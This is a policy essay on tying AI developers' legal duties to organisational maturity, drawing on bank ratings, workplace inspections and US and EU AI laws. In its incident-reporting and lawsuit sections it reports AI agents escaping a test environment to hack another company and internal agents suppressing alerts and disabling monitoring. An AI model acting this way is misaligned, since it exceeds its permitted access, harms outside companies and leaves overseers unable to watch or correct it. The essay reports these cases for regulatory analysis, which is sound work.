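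A bank with an overall rating of 3 gets extra supervision and may face enforcement action, while one rated 4 usually faces formal enforcement. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the overall and management ratings also help determine whether a bank counts as "well managed". A bank with that status can expand in certain ways without asking permission first. A financially sound bank can therefore lose that freedom if examiners rate its management poorly.

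The overall ratings predict failure well, but only in the short term. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential data on more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. Around 550 of those banks failed.

| Overall rating | Share of all banks | Share of banks within a year of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% |
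| 4 | 2% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 70% |

A bank rated 5 had a 30% chance of failing over roughly the next three years, compared with 6% for a bank rated 4 and almost zero for one rated 1 or 2. No score for software companies, factories or AI developers is nearly as predictive.

An AI regulator should not expect the same success, for several reasons. Five of the six components are mainly about money, and a bank fails because it runs out of money. Supervisors also partly decide whether a bank closes, so the rating and the outcome are not independent. Correia and colleagues found that, at longer horizons, simple financial figures predicted failure better than the ratings. Ratings also go out of date quickly. Cole and Gunther's *A CAMEL rating's shelf life* found that publicly available accounts were usually the better guide once a bank had gone more than two quarters without an examination.

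Even a very accurate rating produces many false alarms when failure is rare. One cut-off in the data identified close to 90% of the banks that failed within a year while wrongly flagging about 5% of the others. About 23 banks failed in an average year. If 6,000 banks were open, that cut-off would flag about 21 of the 23 and about 300 banks that survived, so about one flagged bank in 15 would fail. That error rate is acceptable if flagged banks get an extra examination, but not if they are closed.

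There is less evidence on the management rating alone, but the rating seems to add information. *The contribution of on-site examination ratings to an empirical model* found that component ratings helped explain bank failures as well as the overall rating did. It also found that a downgrade raised the risk of failure more when the bank was already weak.

### What stricter examiners achieved

Supervisors spend much more time on banks in trouble. Examinations were 415 days apart on average, but only 177 days apart for banks within a year of failing. Examinations of those banks also lasted longer, at 51 days instead of 31. These figures can't show whether the extra attention helped, because the banks that got it were already failing.

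Correia and colleagues tested this using some smaller banks that alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient. When the financial crisis began in 2007 and 2008, it was largely a matter of luck whose turn it was. Banks that got federal examiners early in the crisis also had stricter supervision later, because overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

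The stricter examiners made banks admit to more losses and pay smaller dividends. They also raised the chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, compared with a usual chance of 3.4% in the sample. Many of these banks were probably insolvent anyway. Supervisors closed them about a year sooner, before managers could gamble with what was left, and the deposit insurance fund lost less on each failure. The drawback was that banks under stricter supervision lent less during the crisis, including to businesses. Two of the three researchers work for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, though they report this drawback plainly.

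Examinations also led banks to correct their own reports. After an examination, a bank within a year of failing had a 30% chance of lowering its stated capital and a 2% chance of raising it. These revisions suggest that self-reports, like those OSHA and the EPA relied on, can leave out a lot until somebody checks them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. Most of the money came from technology start-ups and their investors, in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

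For years, examiners described the bank's weaknesses but still rated it satisfactory. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank with the state of California, published the ratings after the bank collapsed. Management got a 2 every year from 2017 to 2021, and liquidity got a 1, the best possible rating.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Examiners say the bank needs "significant efforts" to improve risk management, but rate management 2 |
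| May 2021 | They rate management 2 again |
| November 2021 | A new, more experienced team considers a downgrade but decides it needs more evidence |
| May 2022 | The team reports serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | It lowers the management and overall ratings to 3 |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers ask to withdraw $42 billion in a day |
| 10 March 2023 | California closes the bank |

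Correia and colleagues write that the bank was rated 2 when it failed, but by then it had been rated 3 for nearly seven months. Even a 3 was too generous, since that rating means failure appears unlikely.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* gives two main reasons for the delay. The bank was profitable and its poor risk management had not yet led to losses, so examiners treated the profits as making up for the management. The new team was also reluctant to overturn a rating that colleagues had issued only months earlier. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one.

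The downgrade did not lead to quick action either. It created a presumption that supervisors would seek an enforcement agreement with the bank. They planned one, but several offices had to approve the text, and it was still a draft 205 days later, when the bank failed after a two-day run by depositors. This illustrates the objection to gradual escalation, which is that an organisation can fail before supervisors complete even one step.

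The case was unusual, since few failing banks had good ratings so close to failure, but it was not the only one that spring. Signature Bank's management was rated 2 until the day before the bank failed, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*.

Regulators have since disagreed over how much weight to give management. In May 2026 the council that coordinates American bank regulators proposed that examiners should generally rate management 3 or worse only if its weaknesses create a material financial risk. Serious breaches of the law and unreliable reporting could still justify a low rating. The proposal would also drop managers' responsiveness to supervisors from the assessment, although regulators use it to decide when to escalate under responsive regulation. The council said management had become the most influential component of the overall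 rating and that examiners should concentrate on serious risks instead of paperwork.

Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that regulators would miss clear signs of future trouble. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports him. When examiners downgraded its management in August 2022, they still thought its finances were satisfactory, so they might have struggled to justify a rating of 3 under the proposed wording. But the case also partly supports the council. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that examiners, who had been busy with the bank's risk-management processes, should have looked much harder at what rising interest rates were doing to its bonds.

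The council (FFIEC, 2026) finalised its revisions on 4 December 2026 with the same emphasis on material risk, and recommended that its members adopt them. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that national-bank examiners will keep using the existing system until their own agency adopts the revisions.

### Do inspections make workplaces safer?

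Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident. Injuries there may fall even if the inspection had no effect, since a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. Choosing which workplaces to inspect at random avoids this problem.

California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random, which allowed a fair comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the companies' survival. The fall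 in costs suggests that the drop in injuries wasn't only under-reporting, because an employer can leave a minor injury out of its records more easily than it can avoid paying for a serious one.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, where OSHA had again picked some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, out of about 27 that would otherwise have occurred. This was also a 9% reduction.

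OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of workplaces, so it matters which ones they choose. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. Three imaginary workplaces show why the choice of rule makes a difference:

| Workplace | Workers | Injuries per 100 workers a year | Injuries expected in five years | Share an inspection prevents | Injuries prevented |
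|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Warehouse | 400 | 5 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Nursing home | 200 | 6 | 60 | 10% | 6 |

An inspector who chooses by injury rate picks the sawmill, one who chooses by the expected number of injuries picks the warehouse, and one who chooses by the number of injuries an inspection would prevent picks the nursing home. In the real data, choosing workplaces by preventable injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices, and choosing by expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Choosing by expected injuries is easier, because the regulator doesn't have to predict how each organisation will respond to an inspection.

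Both methods rely on injury records, which employers keep themselves. One objection, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a regulatory think tank, is that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses dangerous ones that under-report injuries. One suggestion is to look for other signs, such as financial trouble or violations of unrelated regulations.

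For the few largest AI developers, how inspections are targeted matters less than the finding that ordinary inspections changed what employers did. However, inspections of AI companies may achieve less than workplace inspections. Workplace inspectors can look for known hazards, such as unguarded saws, but inspectors of AI companies have no comparable list of faults that reliably lead to harm.

### What triggers control, and what changes

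| Regime | Trigger | Change in scrutiny | Change in duties or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive regulation | The organisation doesn't respond to milder measures | Varies | Penalties, up to loss of a licence |
| Reactor oversight | Indicators and inspection findings | More and larger inspections | Usually none before column 5, when the reactor must stop |
| Bank ratings | Finances and examiners' judgement of management | Longer and more frequent examinations | Less freedom to expand, and extra requirements under enforcement action |
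| OSHA targeting | Reported injuries | An inspection | None |

OSHA and the NRC rely on observed performance, and they usually change only how closely they scrutinise an organisation. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can act on their judgement of a bank's management before any loss has occurred, and this can lead to new restrictions.

The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have gone further in 2022 by seeking an enforcement action that limited the bank's risk-taking, or made it bring in outside reviewers, until it had fixed its management. Such requirements are stricter than those for well-run banks, but they are temporary and tied to named weaknesses. An AI regulator could similarly restrict who may use a developer's new model until the developer has, for example, a working system for handling reports of dangerous behaviour.

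## What do AI laws make obligations depend on now?

AI laws base a developer's obligations mainly on how much computing power it uses to train its models and, in three American states, on its revenue. Neither those states nor the European Union adjusts obligations for how well a developer is run, but they require every company above certain thresholds to adopt some mature practices, such as following a written safety framework. A badly run developer with a powerful model but little revenue can therefore have lighter duties than a large, well-run one.

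### Computing power, then revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both tests. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

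6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

A developer above this threshold counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

| Under SB 53 | Smaller developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
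| Avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Don't punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |
| Highest fine for failing to report an incident | None | $1 million |

A smaller developer that hid a critical incident would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for doing so. The state might still be able to sue under its general law on unfair business practices.

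The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that had sold almost nothing the year before could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on training, and stay in the lighter tier. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation would be in the stricter tier from the start, because its parent company's revenue counts too.

New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, which she signed in March 2026, replaced a computing-based test of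 developers' size with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The RAISE Act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, regardless of how carefully they do it.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual audits. In California, New York and Illinois, only large developers can be fined for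 failing to report an incident.

### Europe's test for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies, which is a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

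The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These requirements do not depend on revenue, so a start-up with no sales has the same duties as Google.

Smaller companies get some relief in how they comply. Under the Act, reporting commitments in the codes of practice should reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need a quality management system, which can be simpler in a smaller company but must still give the level of protection that the Act requires.

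| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company's size | Test of how well it is run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the full duties | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | None for the main duties, though small firms may comply more simply | None |

Four imaginary developers illustrate the combined effect of these tests. All four operate in the EU and in the three states, with every law fully in effect.

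| Developer | Operations used in training | Revenue last year | Well run? | State duties | EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Full | Systemic risk |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | No | Full | Systemic risk |
| C | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | No | Lighter | Systemic risk |
| D | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No | None | Systemic risk |

A and B have the same duties, although B is badly run. C is as badly run as B and may have an equally dangerous model, but American states require less of it because it earns less.

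### The reasons legislators give

California's legislators wrote in the statute that they wanted to watch the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

The first reason supports the computing threshold better than the revenue one. A company that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations is not obviously behind the frontier, whatever its revenue. The revenue test spares companies that might struggle to pay for compliance. The statute makes this purpose clear by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, so that "large" continues to mean well-resourced.

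New York's legislators copied much of California's reasoning, but the findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) leave out the passage about sparing smaller companies. In Illinois, the bill's sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, said that the state should act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. That reason for having a law applies as much to a small developer with a dangerous model as to a large one.

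California's instructions for the annual review suggest why no state bases obligations on organisational quality. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue meets all three criteria well. Computing power meets them fairly well, though companies rarely publish it. A maturity rating would meet them poorly, because appraisers have to visit the company and use their judgement, and the rating can go out of date within months.

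Whether small developers should get relief at all is a separate question, and it depends partly on how much harm they could do.

### Mature practices for everyone covered

No law rewards or punishes maturity directly, but several require practices that a maturity appraiser would look for. Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, implement it, comply with it and review it at least once a year, which is close to the definition of a mature process. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and ensures that its staff follow these procedures. If the company changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

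The weakness of these laws is that the company writes its own standard. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to each subject, and New York requires it to do so "in detail", but neither sets a minimum level of safety, so a regulator could fully enforce a vague framework without making anyone safer. Since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it also has a reason to promise little. Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in its commitments.

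The rules for whistleblowers are more specific. In California and Illinois, a large developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to report a serious danger, update the person who reported it every month on its response, and tell its directors about such reports every quarter. The monthly update makes sense because the survey of Lebanese hospital staff linked feedback about errors with more frequent reporting. However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

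Illinois comes closest to requiring a maturity appraisal. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of published documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. That would be useful to know at a company like OpenAI, whose leaders can make decisions without its safety committee.

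But the auditor doesn't give a grade, and a poor report doesn't by itself add to the company's duties or lead to a fine. The required audit also doesn't cover the law's separate section on incident reports. An auditor would check whether the company has a procedure for identifying incidents, but wouldn't necessarily search for incidents it had failed to report, although hospital records show that such a search is worthwhile.

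Good auditors may also be scarce. California legislators considered requiring audits too. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, the requirement would not have started until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. As enacted, SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

Europe's rules go furthest on culture. Companies can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should decide who oversees the risk, who manages it day to day and who independently checks that the others are doing their jobs, and should give these people enough staff and money. They should also promote "a healthy risk culture". One sign of success listed in the Code is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable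 raising concerns about risk.

This is effectively a safety-climate survey, and it has the same limits as the surveys in chemical and nuclear plants. The Code also lists signs that are harder to fake, such as whether staff use the reporting channels and whether managers act on the reports. Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but they then have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

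The latest promises in the United States are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

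In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of the six has until 31 December to set up an in-house team to check its models' safety and to engage an outside auditor to do the same. Missing the date carries no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also calls the accord nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by the boards will follow in January. The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors will presumably check.

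The accord's terms don't vary with how well each of the six companies is run. Anthropic, which got the best grade in the AI Safety Index, and SpaceX, whose xAI got an F, made the same promises with the same deadline.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that the law should focus on the companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of on particular models. The rules would apply to a company based on its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development.

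One argument for this is that the amount of computation used in training doesn't reliably show how dangerous a model is. Developers can make a model more capable after its main training run, or by letting it work longer on each question, and a threshold that makes sense one year may cover the wrong models the next. Another argument is that many risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single finished model. Whether a spy can steal a model depends on the company's security, and whether an experiment gets out of control depends on how staff run it. Bank supervisors already work this way, examining a bank's management and controls as well as its individual loans.

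The Hugging Face breach partly supports the second argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company ran on experimental models, and SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model until the developer makes it available to others. But the framework SB 53 requires must also cover risks from a company's own use of its models, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The state laws are hybrids in which a model brings a company under the law and the company's revenue determines how much it has to do.

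Spending would be a better second test than revenue for catching rich start-ups. In the earlier example, a company that spent most of $5 billion on training would count as large immediately, rather than after its first good year of sales. New York moved away from this kind of test when it dropped its computing-based measure of size.

The main objection is that a company which spends little can still be dangerous. If a small team found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, a test based on spending would not cover it, but a test based on the model's measured abilities might. A regulator could use both. Either way, regulating companies is different from regulating by maturity. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a regulator would select companies by scale and then examine how they work. That would give it a natural place to consider organisational quality, but two companies of the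 same size would start with the same duties.

### What counted as reportable

The breach was also an early test of the incident-reporting rules. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but their laws weren't yet in effect in July 2026.

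The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It recognises four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its parameters) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

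Nobody died in the breach, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That leaves the fourth kind of reportable incident, which excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. OpenAI could argue that it was testing whether its agents could hack. California could reply that the test wasn't meant to find out whether they would escape OpenAI's controls. The two sides could also disagree about whether the agents deceived anyone and whether catastrophic risk had increased. So it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report that hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

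Under this definition, a developer also wouldn't have to report that a foreign government had stolen its most powerful model, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. New York and Illinois use the same four kinds of incident. The European Code is broader. Under it, companies are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code probably fits the Hugging Face breach better, although a company might dispute whether it covers an experimental model that nobody in Europe could use.

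All these deadlines start only once the developer knows there is something to report. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet a reporting deadline and still report long after the incident, so this is one place where the laws work better when the developer is well run.

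SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public can't easily find out what developers report. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymous and combine reports from different companies, so nobody will be able to use it to compare developers' incident rates or test whether better-run developers have fewer incidents. Developers will probably also file very few reports because the law defines incidents so narrowly, whereas researchers in factories and hospitals learned most from small, common events.

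### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, in the weeks before its agents' summer hacking attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that they had escaped the test environment. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames it on OpenAI's internal culture. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. A court has yet to decide these allegations.

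*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the breach and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside companies, which partly supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out but doesn't show whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

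One allegation bears on how much companies' own disclosures reveal. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures use the same definition, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents. The state got the higher figure through an investigation in which it subpoenaed OpenAI.

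Boone also reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This seems closer to the law's fourth kind of incident than the Hugging Face breach does, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The two laws named on the front of the complaint are general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the first, California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would add up to $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The larger threats are that a judge might order OpenAI to change the practices in question and that it might have to give up profits from them.

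California already had some influence over how OpenAI runs itself. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. If the state wins its lawsuit, a court could add further requirements. OpenAI would then have safety duties that its competitors don't, because of how a court found it had been run, much as a badly managed bank can face an enforcement order.

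## Should immature developers face stricter or looser obligations?

The arguments mostly favour giving immature developers the same safety duties as mature ones whose models could do as much damage, but checking the immature ones more often. This arrangement relies little on maturity scores, which predict accidents weakly at best. Lighter duties make sense for a developer whose models can't do much harm, however mature the company is. There is also a good case for requiring every developer to prove that it follows a few basic practices, such as protecting its models from theft, before it builds a dangerous model.

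### Why ask more of a badly run developer?

Most AI safety rules rely heavily on developers to test their own models, watch for incidents and decide whether anything has gone wrong. A badly run company will probably do this worse, so the same rules give the public less protection from it. For example, a duty to report incidents within 15 days achieves little if the company doesn't notice them. Supporters of stricter duties for immature developers can therefore argue that they only want equal protection, which requires more rules for badly run companies.

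Lawsuits are also a weaker threat to a small company. If a developer worth $100 million causes $10 billion of damage, it can pay for only 1% of the damage before going bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. Its owners may therefore take risks that the owners of a richer company would not. This argument is about wealth rather than maturity, but a start-up can easily be both poor and badly run.

Regulators can look for warning signs without appraising a company's maturity. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking whether companies do only the minimum that existing rules require, exploit loopholes, or accept much more risk than society would. If they do, the paper says regulators should often prescribe specific behaviour or closely monitor how companies carry out more general duties.

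But a company also needs competent staff to carry out extra duties. If it can't keep a reliable log of incidents, the monthly risk reports required by a new duty will be unreliable too. Food regulators face a similar problem. *Risk Regulation and Compliance* (Hutter and Amodu, 2008) reviewed British food safety regulation for a public inquiry into an outbreak of E. coli food poisoning in South Wales. It describes research in which small food businesses took compliance to mean doing whatever an inspector told them, and gave little thought to the law itself. Adding legal requirements probably wouldn't have made those businesses safer, though more inspections might have.

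It is also unclear what should be stricter. If 1 in 100,000 is the right limit on a mature company's chance of causing a catastrophe, there is no obvious reason to demand 1 in 1,000,000 from an immature one, since a given risk is equally bad whoever creates it. The immature company may, however, need more safeguards to meet the same limit.

### Why ask less?

Compliance has fixed costs. If writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor and running a reporting system cost $2 million a year whatever the company's size, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $2 billion and 5% for one that earns $40 million. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also says that regulation can affect smaller actors disproportionately, though it gives no figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that organisations should have the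 resources to comply with their legal obligations, and notes that legislators often exempt small businesses for this reason. Some American recordkeeping rules, for example, don't apply to businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue.

Heavy obligations can also protect the companies that already dominate. If only five developers can afford to comply, they will have no new competitors. The regulator will depend on those five for most of its technical knowledge, which makes it harder to stand up to them.

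These are good reasons to help small companies but poor reasons to go easier on immature ones, since a company's size and wealth don't determine how well it is run. If duties became heavier as a company's management improved, a start-up that hired a head of safety and began logging its failures would raise its own costs, so it might sensibly decide to stay immature.

The fixed costs also look smaller compared with the cost of building a powerful model. If the company that earns $40 million spent $200 million on training, the $2 million in fixed costs would be 1% of that. A government that still considers this too expensive can subsidise the costs or pay for outside testing without lowering safety standards.

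Narrowing the scope of the law probably protects competition more than making the duties lenient. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight only for companies that develop frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose ones), and something less onerous for the vast majority of AI systems. Most start-ups, however well or badly run, would then never face the demanding rules.

### How much harm can a small developer do?

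A better argument for leniency is that fewer people use a small developer's products. The harm to expect from a developer in a year is

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three imaginary developers. Alder is large and well run. Birch is small and badly run, but its model is as capable as Alder's. Cedar is like Birch except that its model, which summarises legal documents, couldn't contribute to a catastrophe.

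| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 10 billion | 50 million | 50 million |
| Harmful failures per million conversations | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm per failure | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Expected harm from ordinary use** | **$10 million** | **$250,000** | **$250,000** |
| Yearly chance that theft or release of the model leads to a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Harm from the catastrophe | $10 billion | $10 billion | – |
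| **Expected harm from catastrophe** | **$10 million** | **$50 million** | **0** |
| **Total expected harm a year** | **$20 million** | **$50.25 million** | **$250,000** |

In ordinary use, Birch fails five times as often per conversation as Alder but does a fortieth of the harm, because Alder has 200 times as many conversations. A regulator concerned only with ordinary use would be right to spend most of its time on Alder.

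A catastrophe doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has. A thief who copies Birch's model gets something as dangerous as Alder's and can use it as often as he likes. The same is true if Birch publishes the model and somebody removes its safeguards. Once catastrophes are included, Birch is two and a half times as dangerous as Alder.

This result depends on the invented numbers. If a catastrophe caused less than about $2.4 billion in damage, Alder would still do more harm in total. Thieves may also try harder to steal from a famous company, which would narrow the gap between 0.1% and 0.5%. But if a catastrophe caused $10 billion in damage, Birch would remain the greater danger as long as its chance of one was above about 0.2%, or twice Alder's.

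The number of small developers matters too. Forty companies like Birch would together do as much harm through ordinary use as Alder does. If there were 40, and their risks of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 18%.

Cedar could also turn into Birch without growing. Williams and colleagues study downstream developers, some of them individuals, who modify models that other companies built. They can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident, and the risk may be greater if the original developer has published the model's weights. A downstream developer may also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of its changes. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications, and would add duties for downstream developers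 only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

According to Hutter and Amodu, regulators who target inspections by risk typically rate small businesses as low risk, but food poisoning outbreaks in Scotland and Wales showed that one small business can be very dangerous. The Welsh outbreak, in 2005, made 157 people ill and killed a five-year-old boy. The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak* reports that the inquiry held a single butcher, William Tudor, responsible.

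### The same loss, whoever caused it

The moral case for equal duties is that people outside a company have the same claim to protection whoever puts them at risk. The boy's family would have suffered the same loss if a supermarket had sold the meat. Being poor or badly managed doesn't give a company a good excuse to protect people less.

There is also a practical argument that regulators can't measure maturity well enough to base legal duties on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. This helps explain why current laws use computing power and revenue instead.

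British food regulators tried to measure something close to maturity. When Hutter and Amodu wrote, inspectors in England and Wales were scoring food businesses on "management confidence", meaning how far the inspector trusted the management. Hutter and Amodu report that researchers had found weaknesses in the scoring, which relied partly on the inspector's subjective judgement. An owner can also mislead inspectors into misjudging a business. The inquiry chairman said Tudor's dishonesty had made inspections less effective, but that the inspectors had also missed clues about how he managed food safety.

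The moral argument supports equal limits on risk, but not an equal number of inspections. If Birch is more likely than Alder to lose control of a dangerous model, inspecting both once a year leaves the public less safe from Birch. A regulator that has seen one company ignore its own alarms also has good reason to treat that company differently from the others. The practical argument is weaker against varying inspections than against varying duties, because a mistake about inspections does less harm.

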